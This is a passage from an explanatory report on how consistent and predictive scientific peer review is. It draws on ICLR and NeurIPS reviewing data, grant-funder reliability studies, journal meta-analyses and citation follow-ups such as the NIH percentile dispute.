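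The most likely reason is that ICLR's public record keeps only final scores, which reviewers have already adjusted toward one another's during discussion. Consistent with this, real reviewers gave unanimous scores more often than the model predicts (23.7% of papers in 2020, versus 19.2%). The model also ignores chance in the area chairs' decisions, which could account for most of the gap by itself, and it uses one conference's scores to predict another's results. Huang cannot tell how much each of these contributes.

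In a second test, Huang took 18,740 real papers with at least four reviews, split four reviewers of each into two pairs, and applied the decision formula to each pair's scores. The pairs disagreed on 29.6% of papers, and the model had predicted 29.4%. But both pairs had taken part in the same discussion, so the test could not detect the problem found in the NeurIPS comparison, and the model could seem accurate despite it.

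The NeurIPS comparison is also limited, because it can rule out a model whose reviewers are far too reliable but not one whose reviewers are much too noisy. When Huang raised the single-reviewer reliability from 0.38 to 0.7, the modelled disagreement fell to 11.5%, which the experiment clearly rules out. Lowering the reliability to 0.2 gave 25.6%, which fits the experiment well.

### Has ICLR become less consistent?

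Huang found no robust trend in modelled disagreement between 2017 and 2025. If every paper had two reviewers, it would rise by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise disappears when the simulation includes withdrawn papers, which made up a quarter of the 2025 records but none of those from 2017. With the actual number of reviewers, the rise is only 0.25 points a year and could easily be due to chance. It is smaller partly because ICLR added a fourth reviewer in 2021, which lowered disagreement.

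This is weak evidence that nothing changed. With only nine yearly values, the analysis could reliably detect a rise of 0.6 or 0.7 points a year, or about five points over the period. It would probably have missed a smaller change.

In November 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues reported a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model. They used the scores that reviewers gave before the authors replied and the discussion took place. Other researchers had saved these scores before reviewers changed them. The simulated conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average first-round scores and breaks ties at random.

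| Year | Reviewed papers (counted) | Correlation between two reviewers, first round (modelled) | Same, final scores (modelled) | Accepted papers that a rerun accepts again (modelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 56% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 54% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 54% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | – | 52% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | – | 47% |

This corresponds to a rise in the flip rate from 44% to 53%, compared with 68% for random selection. In the simulations, a paper in the top tenth, judged by what its reviewers agree on, had a 13% chance of rejection for 2023 and a 25% chance for 2027.

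The two analyses are compatible. For final scores from 2023 to 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues and Huang estimate the same reliabilities to two decimal places, and neither finds a trend. The decline appears only in reviewers' first-round scores, which have become worse at distinguishing between papers.

The first-round figures are probably the better guide to how independent reviewers would judge a paper. With four reviewers per committee, the NeurIPS experiment implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.26, close to ICLR's first-round values and well below its final ones. But the simulated conference decides on first-round scores alone, so the 47% is not a forecast of how many papers ICLR would accept again.

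### Papers crowding around the cutoff

The correlation can fall because reviewers become more careless or because papers become harder to tell apart, as happens with range restriction in grant studies. Arbuzov and colleagues could check which had happened because ICLR used the same scale and form from 2023 to 2025.

The variance among reviewers' scores for the same paper fell by about 10%, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by about 33%, from 0.73 to 0.49. The correlation between two reviewers' scores, calculated directly from these values, fell from 0.24 to 0.19. If the variance between papers had stayed at 0.73, the correlation would have risen to 0.26.

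Scores changed at the top of the scale. Scores of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all scores, while scores of 5, just below the threshold, rose from 32.3% to 35.6%. The share of papers with an average of at least 6 fell from 21% to 13%. Low scores stayed at about a third of the total. All of these figures come from counts.

Arbuzov and colleagues cannot say whether the share of outstanding papers fell or reviewers became reluctant to give an 8. Reviewers did not simply move all their scores towards the middle, because that would have reduced both variances by the same proportion. The result for a researcher with a good paper is the same in either case, because more papers have averages close to the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome.

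### The surge of 2027

ICLR was already short of reviewers before the 2027 conference. It counted 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025, but 18% more reviewers. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author had never published at a major conference in the field. It would reject excess papers at random. ICLR set these limits because, according to its guidelines, growth "has begun to strain the review system."

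The number of reviewed papers more than doubled, to 40,458. At the 2023 to 2025 growth rate, it would have reached about 26,400. Many people blame AI writing tools for the increase, but Arbuzov and colleagues had no data to test this.

Reviewing changed at the same time. The average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1, and the scale shrank from six levels to four. To separate the effects, Arbuzov and colleagues started from the simulated 2026 conference and changed one feature at a time. The share of accepted papers that a rerun would accept again fell by 5.5 percentage points in total:

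| Change from 2026 to 2027 | Points lost (modelled) |
|---|---|
| Lower correlation between reviewers | 0.8 |
| Fewer reviews per paper | 2.6 to 3.3 |
| Four-level scale | 1.4 to 2.1 |

The effects of the last two changes are given as ranges because they depend on which change is made first. The coarse scale matters because the average of three scores from 1 to 4 can take only ten values. In the simulation, the cutoff falls on the same average, 2.33, whether the conference accepts 17% of papers or 38%.

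From 2023 to 2027, the lower correlation and the changes to the review process each account for about half of the decline. The part due to the lower correlation built up gradually. The rest came in a single year, and ICLR could reverse it. The lower correlation can be traced to papers crowding together only up to 2025, because the scale changed in both 2026 and 2027.

The 2027 scores were collected on 6 November 2026, early in the discussion period. Any reviews that arrived later would reduce the loss from fewer reviews. Some reviewers may also have already adjusted their scores. In the 2023 round, the modelled correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31 within 15 days, so if 2027 followed the same pattern, the snapshot slightly overstates first-round agreement.

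### What happens between the first and final scores

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, counted how scores changed at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. They raised 17% and 23%, and lowered about 1%. The changes still pushed nearly a fifth of the papers out of the top 30% by average score.

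The average gap between two reviewers of the same paper shrank by about a tenth. It shrank by 41% and 48% for papers ICLR chose for oral presentation, but by only 7% and 6% for rejected papers. Some of this difference arises because chairs choose orals after seeing the final scores, and are more likely to choose a paper if all its reviewers ended up enthusiastic.

Among papers that stayed in the process in 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues calculated that the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.33. It rose mainly because variance between papers increased from 0.37 to 0.90, while variance among reviewers of the same paper fell modestly, from 2.12 to 1.81. Reviewers had mostly raised the scores of papers that ICLR went on to accept, which separated those papers from the rest.

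A second committee might not have raised the scores of the same papers. At NeurIPS in 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the correlation between committees barely changed during discussion. If ICLR is similar, much of the extra agreement in its final scores is specific to one committee, which would explain why Huang's model overstated consistency.

Reviewers tend to move their scores towards those of their colleagues. In 2025 they raised about half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other scores, but lowered only 5% of those at least 2.5 points above it. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern at ACL, a language-processing conference, in 2018. A reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores, while the authors' reply had only a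 marginal effect. But about as many papers at ACL lost points as gained them, so discussion does not always raise scores.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated discussion without new information, which shows what this pull could do by itself. Agreement rose while selection got worse. Selection could not have improved, since the simulated reviewers learned nothing, but the simulation gives an estimate of how much worse it could get. In the version for 2025, about a third of the papers that entered the accepted list belonged in the top group, compared with half of those they displaced.

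One reason is that raising low scores without lowering high ones favours papers whose reviewers disagree. Among real papers with the same first-round average in 2025, ICLR accepted 35% of those with a single unusually low score and 29% of those without one. In the simulation, this preference only adds noise, because errors are as likely to be too high as too low. It would make sense if lone low scores were usually mistakes.

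The simulation reproduced about three-fifths of the real increase in agreement. The rest could come from reviewers learning the same thing from the authors' reply. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, looked for signs of this in 73,000 pairs of first and final scores from the same two years. They asked a language model to guess each first score from the review's text. Reviewers later raised their score 32% of the time when the text sounded more favourable than the score, and 8% when it sounded less favourable. Some increases therefore seem to correct scores that were harsher than the reviewer's comments.

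Louis and colleagues then tried to predict which scores would rise in a smaller set of reviews where the authors had replied. Given one score that rose and one that didn't, they could identify the one that rose 75% of the time from the first reviews alone, and 80% of the time when they added the exchange with the authors. The replies seem to matter, but much of the movement is predictable before the authors reply. Neither this study nor Kargaran and colleagues' had a comparison group of reviewers who never saw the other reviewers' scores, so they cannot separate persuasion from conformity.

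### The same score in different research areas

Both models assume that a given score means the same thing for every paper in the same year. In July 2026, Xu, Dai and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, using 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They found that acceptance rates ranged from 18% for papers on recognition to 46% for papers on radiance fields, a way of building 3D scenes from images.

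Acceptance rates still differed by topic among papers with the same average score. At a score of about 5, ICLR accepted 53% of papers in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful. Picking the extremes exaggerates the difference, because each topic had only about 80 such papers. Even if all 55 topics had the same underlying rate, chance would put the top five at about 39% and the bottom five at about 20%. The figures also combine six years with different standards.

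In 2026 alone, the median difference in acceptance rate between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points. Chance could produce a gap of that size if each topic had around 60 papers. Stronger evidence comes from a model that predicts acceptance from a paper's score and year. Adding the paper's topic improved the predictions by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.018). Topic therefore seems to matter, but the typical effect could be small.

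Reviewers in one area may be more generous than those in another, and chairs may be right to correct for it. Xu and colleagues therefore do not conclude that chairs treat some areas unfairly. They object that ICLR does not record such corrections, so nobody outside the conference can check them.

Differences between areas can also distort estimates of consistency. If all the reviewers in an area are generous, the models treat their generosity as paper quality, as they do with any error that reviewers share. A chair who corrects for this seems to depart from the scores at random, even though another chair might make the same correction.

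## Agreement in the ordinary records of funders and journals

Since the 1960s, researchers have used the records of funders and journals to study agreement between reviewers. These records cover far more submissions than any repeat-review experiment, and the reviewers knew that funding or publication depended on their scores. Many funders also collect scores before reviewers meet, so these scores are more independent than ICLR's final scores.

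Funders' and journals' records contain only one decision per submission, so researchers have to use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate what a second group of reviewers would have decided. The formula worked well for the NSF proposals of the 1970s. Staff also match reviewers to proposals instead of assigning them at random, so the reviewers of one proposal may be more alike than two separately recruited groups would be.

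### Agreement on grant proposals

Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, in *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals*, analysed about 10,000 ratings from the Australian Research Council. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, used 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, whose board relies heavily on written reviews from abroad. The table also covers four Norwegian funders and the Marie Curie Actions, an EU programme that pays for researchers' training and their moves between countries.

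| Funder | Ratings | One reviewer | Average of a proposal's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council, science | 7,153 | 0.19 | about 0.50 (4.3 reviewers) |
| Australian Research Council, social science and humanities | 2,870 | 0.21 | about 0.53 (4.3 reviewers) |
| Austrian Science Fund | 23,414 | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8 reviewers) |
| Research Council of Norway | 75,184 | 0.23 | 0.50 (3.5 reviewers) |
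| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4,909 | 0.29 | 0.65 (4.7 reviewers) |
| Foundation Dam, Norway | 7,859 | 0.18 | 0.50 (4.6 reviewers) |
| Kavli Trust, Norway | 1,332 | 0.26 | 0.61 (4.5 reviewers) |
| Marie Curie Actions, 2007–2013 | 74,691 | about 0.40 | 0.67 (3 reviewers) |

The values marked "about" come from the Spearman-Brown formula. Erosheva and colleagues point out that the Australian council had already removed the weakest 22% of proposals, which makes the Australian figures slightly too low for a fair comparison. If reviewers had a reliability of 0.26 for all proposals, as in Austria, removing exactly the worst 22% would lower it to about 0.17. The Australian and Austrian reviewers may therefore have been equally consistent.

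### Why the Marie Curie figures look better

Three reviewers score each Marie Curie proposal separately, then meet to agree on a final score. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals and reported high agreement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.67. Guthrie and colleagues cite the study as a contrast to the low agreement found elsewhere.

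Most of the contrast comes from comparing an average of several reviewers' scores with single reviewers' scores. Pina and colleagues do not say which their 0.67 describes, but their other results imply that it is almost certainly the average. When two reviewers scored the same criterion, such as impact, their scores correlated at 0.29 to 0.37. If the criteria count equally, the published correlations imply that two reviewers' total scores correlate at about 0.39. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives 0.66 for an average of three reviewers, which nearly matches the 0.67. The reliability of one reviewer is therefore about 0.40.

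Pina and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on the *average deviation*, the average distance between each reviewer's score and the mean score for the proposal. The median was 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Because most proposals score around 80, even reviewers with unrelated opinions would often give similar scores. With a reliability of 0.40, the average deviation would be only about 30% larger if the three reviewers had each read a different proposal.

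A reliability of 0.40 is still higher than at the other funders, and the reason is unclear. Most of these proposals were for individual fellowships, which might explain the difference if reviewers agree more about researchers than about projects. Forscher's reviewers agreed most about the investigator, and *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2006) found that Australian reviewers agreed more about the researcher (0.572, apparently for an average) than about the project (0.475). But the Marie Curie reviewers agreed less about the researcher (about 0.30) than about the training or the plans for carrying out the project (about 0.36).

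Even a reliability of 0.67 leaves a lot to luck when money is short. About 15% of applicants for individual fellowships succeed, and at that success rate the flip rate is about 50%, the same as at NeurIPS.

The consensus meetings changed scores very little. The final score had a correlation of 0.957 with the average of the three initial scores, so Pina and colleagues suggest that the programme could skip the meeting for most proposals. But under the normal model, this correlation means that the meetings replace nearly a fifth of the winners when 15% of proposals win funding. The data do not show whether the replacements are better.

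### The Norwegian study

In September 2026, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues published *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of what affects agreement between grant reviewers. They collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders from 2013 to 2024. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal approved the questions and methods before the researchers analysed the data. They had already published 15 predictions in their *Registered report protocol* (2025), so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

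The researchers excluded reviews with missing data and those with no second review of the same type, which left 89,284 reviews. They measured disagreement as the distance between each review's score, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average score for that application. Their model groups reviews by application, within a programme and a funder, and also by reviewer, since one reviewer may have read many applications. It can therefore distinguish applications on which reviewers disagree from reviewers who often differ from their colleagues.

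The average distance was 0.57 points. Agreement was low by the usual standard, since single-reviewer reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, which many researchers regard as good.

| Comparison | Difference in disagreement |
|---|---|
| All reviewers of the same gender, compared with an even split | 2% less |
| Reviewers' ages more varied, by one standard deviation | 1% more |
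| More reviewers from the youngest fifth | none detected |
| Outside experts, compared with in-depth panel reviewers | 15% more |
| In-depth panel reviewers, compared with ordinary panel members | 6% less |
| Larger grant requested | none detected |
| Grant sizes in the programme more varied, by one standard deviation | 2% less |
| Ten years later | 12% less |

The results supported only four of the 15 predictions, and for four others the effect was significant in the opposite direction. Most surprisingly, outside experts, chosen for their knowledge of the topic, disagreed about 10% more than ordinary panel members and 15% more than other in-depth reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, and that they may receive the most complex applications.

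The result for experience is weak evidence because the researchers had no record of how much reviewing people had done and used their age instead. An older reviewer may be new to reviewing, and people of different ages may have been trained differently.

The measure of disagreement also depends on the number of reviewers. Each score is included in the average it is compared with, so scores tend to be closer to the average when there are fewer of them. With equally noisy reviewers, the expected distance from the average is 15% larger for three reviewers than for two. The model did not include the number of reviewers, so if experts typically worked in larger or smaller groups than panel members, group size could explain part of the difference between them. The same applies to the smaller effects.

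Hesselberg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in disagreement came from different sources. Reviewers accounted for 3%, applications for 24% and funders for 17%, while 55% was unexplained. The team concludes that disagreement arises mostly from ambiguity in particular applications and from chance in human judgement, and much less from stable traits of reviewers. However, when an application has two reviewers, both scores are always the same distance from their average, so some of the 24% would appear even if all applications were equally ambiguous.

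A simpler calculation better supports the conclusion about reviewers. When the researchers adjusted every reviewer's scores to remove harshness and leniency, disagreement fell by only 1.5%. Funders will apparently gain little consistency by correcting for harsh reviewers.

The Foundation Dam had both the lowest disagreement in points (0.54) and the lowest single-reviewer reliability (0.18). Its scores varied less than those of the other funders, so its reviewers gave similar scores without agreeing much on which applications were better. The Kavli Trust's average disagreement was 1.00, but it had only 12 reviewers. Excluding it removes almost all of the variation between funders.

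### Agreement between journal reviewers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) is the main summary for journals. It combines 70 estimates of agreement from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts and conference abstracts. The 26 estimates that used kappa averaged 0.17. The other 44 used intraclass or ordinary correlations. They averaged 0.34 when the studies were treated as measuring different true values, and 0.23 when they were treated as measuring the same one, which gives large studies much more weight.

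The two averages differ because larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues estimate an expected reliability of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for a study of 500. The number of manuscripts explained nearly half of the variation between studies. They attribute the lower agreement in larger studies to publication bias. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds high agreement, so small studies that find little agreement may stay unpublished, while large studies get published whether agreement is high or low.

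This explanation is plausible and suggests that the true average is closer to 0.23 than to 0.34. But the analysis cannot rule out that agreement really is higher in small studies, perhaps because they tend to come from specialised journals whose reviewers think alike. Bornmann and colleagues also found higher agreement in studies that did not describe the rating scale, an omission they consider a sign of poor quality. That result is less certain because only four estimates came from such studies.

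Hiding authors' names made no detectable difference, but only three of the estimates came from journals known to do this.

### Do reviewers agree more on rejection?

In *Reflections from the peer review mirror*, Cicchetti concludes that reviewers of both manuscripts and grants agree more about poor submissions than about good ones. His evidence for journals was the gap described earlier, with higher percentage agreement on rejection than on acceptance. To measure it, he sorted each recommendation into "accept", which included acceptance subject to revision, or "reject", which included invitations to resubmit.

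When there are only two categories, the different rates of acceptance and rejection explain the whole gap between agreement on acceptance and agreement on rejection. The lowest figures he found were 44% for acceptance and 70% for rejection. If two reviewers recommend acceptance equally often, these figures imply that each does so for about 35% of manuscripts. Random recommendations at that rate would agree 35% of the time on acceptance and 65% on rejection. The reviewers therefore improve on chance by 9 of a possible 65 points for acceptance and 5 of a possible 35 for rejection. Both are about 14% of the possible improvement, and the two shares are always equal when reviewers recommend acceptance at the same rate.

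The gap should therefore reverse at a journal whose reviewers usually recommend acceptance. Pina and colleagues cite a general medical journal where agreement was 84% on acceptance and 31% on rejection. If that study calculated agreement in the same way, its reviewers recommended acceptance about 81% of the time and had a kappa of 0.15, so they were about as consistent as the reviewers in the example above, despite the reversed gap.

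Numerical scores test agreement better, but the results are mixed. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* (Pina, Buljan and colleagues, 2021) extended the Marie Curie study to 75,624 proposals. In the later years, proposals whose three reviewers all scored within 10 points of one another averaged a final score of 85.1, compared with 70.3 when every pair differed by more than 10 points. Reviewers seem to agree more on good proposals, but this may be because they have little room to differ near the top of a 100-point scale.

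On the other hand, Erosheva and colleagues found that reliability estimates fell to zero more easily among the best grant proposals than among the worst. Both results could be true if weak proposals differ more from one another than strong ones do. Reviewers could then disagree by more points about weak proposals and still rank them more consistently than strong ones.

### Physics and social science

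Reviewers agree more in physics than in social science by some measures but not others. People often expect more agreement in physics because social scientists have fewer shared standards.

For individual Marie Curie fellowships from 2007 to 2013, reviewers' scores for the same proposal had an average deviation of 5.4 points in physics and 7.6 in economics, social sciences and humanities. Final scores also varied more in the second group, with a standard deviation of 12.4 compared with 9.0 in physics. The average deviation was about 60% of the standard deviation in both groups, so reviewers disagreed by a similar amount relative to the spread of final scores.

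The Austrian records show the same pattern. The table uses estimates from one of Mutz and colleagues' models, on a 100-point scale.

| Field | Variance between proposals | Variance among reviewers of the same proposal | Single-reviewer reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 81 | 157 | 0.34 |
| Social sciences | 71 | 243 | 0.23 |
| Natural sciences | 36 | 134 | 0.21 |

Reviewers in the natural sciences gave scores that differed by the fewest points but had the lowest reliability of the three, because their proposals received such similar scores. This may also explain an apparent conflict with results from Norway, where Hesselberg and colleagues found 13% more disagreement in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences. They measured disagreement in points, and by that measure Austrian reviewers also disagreed more in the humanities than in the natural sciences.

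The other comparisons do not show clearly higher agreement in the physical sciences. In Australia, reliability was 0.19 in science and 0.21 in social science and humanities, and in the NSF experiment economists agreed slightly more than solid-state physicists. Bornmann and colleagues found no effect of discipline among journals, but with only seven estimates from the natural sciences they could have missed a large effect. If reliability in the social sciences is 0.33, their results are compatible with a reliability between about 0.19 and 0.45 in the natural sciences.

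Reliability can differ more between closely related fields than between physics and social science, and the ranking of fields changes from one funder to another. Guthrie and colleagues cite a study that found a reliability of 0.45 in biology and 0.20 in medicine. In Austria, however, the biosciences had the lowest reliability of any field, at 0.18, compared with 0.23 for medicine. How each funder chooses proposals and reviewers may therefore matter as much as the subject.

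### Is NeurIPS unusual?

To compare NeurIPS with other conferences, journals and funders, suppose that they all used four reviewers per submission and accepted 22.7%, as NeurIPS did in its 2021 experiment. The normal model then gives the following flip rates.

| Source of reviews | Single-reviewer reliability | Correlation between two groups of four | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | 0.19–0.21 | 0.48–0.52 | 53–55% |
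| Four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.47–0.62 | 47–56% |
| Journals | 0.23–0.34 | 0.54–0.67 | 43–51% |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.58 | 49% |
| **NeurIPS 2021** | **0.26** | **0.59** | **49%** |
| **NeurIPS 2014** | **0.29** | **0.62** | **47%** |
| NIH | 0.34 | 0.67 | 43% |
| Marie Curie Actions | 0.40 | 0.73 | 40% |

NeurIPS is near the middle of the range. The comparison is rough, because the funders differ in how they select proposals for review and match them to reviewers, and the NeurIPS values come from committees that had discussed the papers. Comparing kappas leads to a similar conclusion. The kappa of 0.34 for NeurIPS committees in 2021 is twice the 0.17 for journals, but the journal figure is for single reviewers. A single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 implies a kappa of about 0.15 at the NeurIPS acceptance rate, which is close to the journal figure.

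NeurIPS's decisions look more arbitrary than those of some funders in large part because NeurIPS is more selective. The Austrian Science Fund approved 44% of proposals between 1999 and 2009. At that approval rate, its reviewers' scores imply a flip rate of about 37%, even though its individual reviewers were no more reliable than those at NeurIPS and each proposal had fewer reviewers.

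## Whether review scores predict later results

Consistency experiments cannot show whether the best-scoring papers and grants turn into the best research, so researchers have followed submissions for years after review, mostly by counting citations.

### The limit that reliability sets

The square root of a score's reliability, √R, is its correlation with the opinion that reviewers share, as *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* explains. If the random error in the score has no connection with what later happens to the paper, it can only weaken the link between score and outcome:

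correlation of score with outcome = √R × correlation of shared opinion with outcome

The last term is at most 1, so a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed √R. This limit is 0.77 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees and 0.51 for a single reviewer. If the shared opinion had a correlation of 0.4 with later citations, the committee's score would have a correlation of 0.31 and a single reviewer's score 0.20.

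These limits are fairly high, so unreliable reviewing alone cannot explain a correlation close to zero. Adding reviewers raises the limit but does not change the last term.

The formula fails if luck in the review affects the outcome. A lucky score can get a paper into a famous conference, where more people read and cite it, so the score seems to predict citations better than it does.

### NeurIPS 2014, seven years later

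Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 papers that the 2014 conference accepted, including those outside the duplicate-review experiment. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate. Reviewers had judged each paper's quality and likely impact, and had also rated their confidence in their own review from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain).

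| Reviewers' answer | Correlation between committees (166 papers) | Correlation with citations (414 accepted papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The committees agreed most about quality, which predicted citations least. The correlation of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from zero.

The comparison puts the quality score at a slight disadvantage. Chairs chose papers largely by that score, so accepted papers differ less in quality than all submissions did, while their range of confidence should be closer to that of all submissions. Under the normal model, if the chairs had accepted the top quarter by quality score, a correlation of about 0.10 among all submissions would have shrunk to 0.05 among accepted papers. Even 0.10 is well below the correlation for confidence.

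Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers' confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, since reviewers feel surer about a clear paper and other researchers find it easier to use. Reviewers may also feel surer about popular topics, where papers get more citations whatever their quality, and the correlations are consistent with either explanation.

Cortes and Lawrence then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers by similar title and the same contact author. They found 680, of which 177 were only on the preprint server arXiv, 76 were PDFs elsewhere online, and 427 had appeared in another conference or journal. AAAI, a general AI conference, published 72, perhaps partly because its deadline was six days after the NeurIPS decisions. AISTATS, which covers AI and statistics, published 57, and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, published 33. CVPR, JMLR, IJCAI, ICLR, UAI and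 NeurIPS itself in later years each published between 11 and 17. Together these nine outlets, all of which Cortes and Lawrence consider top-tier, published 246 of the papers, nearly a fifth of those rejected. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, quality scores correlated with citations at 0.22. They concluded that the 2014 review process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

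### Do reviewers recognise only the weak papers?

That conclusion rests on the gap between the correlations of 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones, and selection explains part of that gap. If scores predict citations equally well at every level and the chairs accepted the top quarter by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is lower, but chance would produce a discrepancy at least that large about 8% of the time.

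The chairs did not select strictly by score, which may have further lowered the correlation among accepted papers. A paper with mediocre scores was accepted only if an area chair saw merit in it that the scores did not reflect. If area chairs were often right, the lowest-scoring accepted papers would be unusually good for their scores, and scores would seem less related to later results than they are.

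Publication venue could also have widened the gap. The accepted papers all appeared at the same conference, while the rejected ones appeared anywhere from ICML to a personal web page. If the better-scoring rejected papers reached more prominent venues and gained citations as a result, the correlation would rise among rejected papers only. *Twin Papers* (2022), which tries to isolate the causal effect of venue on citations, estimates that papers get clearly more citations from appearing at STOC than at SODA, both conferences in theoretical computer science. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) finds that papers at selective conferences get more citations, but cautions that venue may not be the cause, since authors may choose less competitive venues for papers they expect to get little attention.

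Including the 584 untraced papers, 46% of all rejections, could raise or lower the correlation. Papers that were never posted have few citations or none. If most of them also had low scores, the real correlation among rejected papers is higher than 0.22. Other untraced papers may have succeeded under new titles that the search missed.

In larger samples, review scores do seem to carry some information about accepted papers. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, correlated review scores with the logarithm of citations per month for accepted papers that had been cited at least once.

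| Accepted papers | Number | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 414 | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023 | 7,801 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| ICLR 2018–2023 | 4,920 | 0.12 to 0.19 |

The 95% interval for 2014 runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, which includes the later NeurIPS values. The 2014 result therefore probably reflects a weak relationship that 414 papers were too few to detect, rather than no relationship.

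Data from ICML 2023 show the opposite pattern to 2014. In *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2026) compared the highest- and lowest-scoring papers of each author who had submitted several. Among accepted papers, those with higher final review scores were cited more. The study detected no such difference among rejected or withdrawn papers.

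Reviewers at ICLR 2025 seem to have recognised some of the strongest papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) examined 126 submissions and counted the 13 most cited as the top tenth. The ten papers with the best human scores included five of those 13, whereas ten random picks would have included about one. The sample is small, and good scores may have raised citations by winning some of these papers acceptance and publicity. Still, high and low scores both seem slightly informative, which casts doubt on the claim that reviewers can spot only weak papers.

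### The dispute over NIH grants

Hesselberg and colleagues quote an earlier evidence review by Guthrie and colleagues, which calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". The largest study of grants appears more favourable. In a 2015 paper, Li and Agha followed 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They asked whether panels' percentile scores, on which lower is better, predicted results beyond what the applicant's CV would predict. Science in the Classroom reprints the paper with notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?*

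| Grants compared | Fewer citations when the percentile is about 10 points worse |
|---|---|
| All | 18.6% |
| Same panel and year | 19.6% |
| Also similar publication records | 15.2% |
| Also similar careers, earlier grants, institutions and demographics | 14.8% |

With all these controls, a percentile about 10 points worse was also associated with 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The relationship was steepest among the best scores, which is further evidence that reviewers can do more than weed out bad work.

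Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH seldom funds anything worse today. Within this group, the percentile accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a more productive grant has a better score than a less productive one, was 0.54, barely above the 0.50 of a coin toss. Of the grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% received no citations. They suggested that reviewers could identify just the top 20%, and the NIH could then choose among them by lottery or by its own priorities.

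The two analyses are compatible because one describes averages and the other describes individual grants. In the reanalysis, each percentile point was associated with a difference of 9.6 citations, so ten points correspond to 96 citations, a third of the full-sample average of 291 per funded grant. But the standard deviation was 574 citations, six times the 96-citation difference, so other differences between grants matter far more. Although an agency that funds thousands of grants can expect noticeably more citations if it follows the scores, a ten-point gap is almost no help in predicting which of two particular grants will be cited more.

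Range restriction also makes the scores look less informative. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give the example of a selection test for pilots, whose scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The range of scores is narrow even across all funded grants, since 97% of the new R01s that the NIH funded in 2007 and 2008 were in the top 30 percentiles.

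Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH, consider such follow-ups invalid as tests of peer review for another reason too. NIH institutes funded about 15% of these grants out of order, choosing applications that looked better than their scores. They also negotiated changes to projects, cutting budgets and durations most for those with worse scores, so the scores applied to proposals that nobody carried out as written. Li and Agha found that among the 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, worse scores went with *more* citations, probably because of the out-of-order selection.

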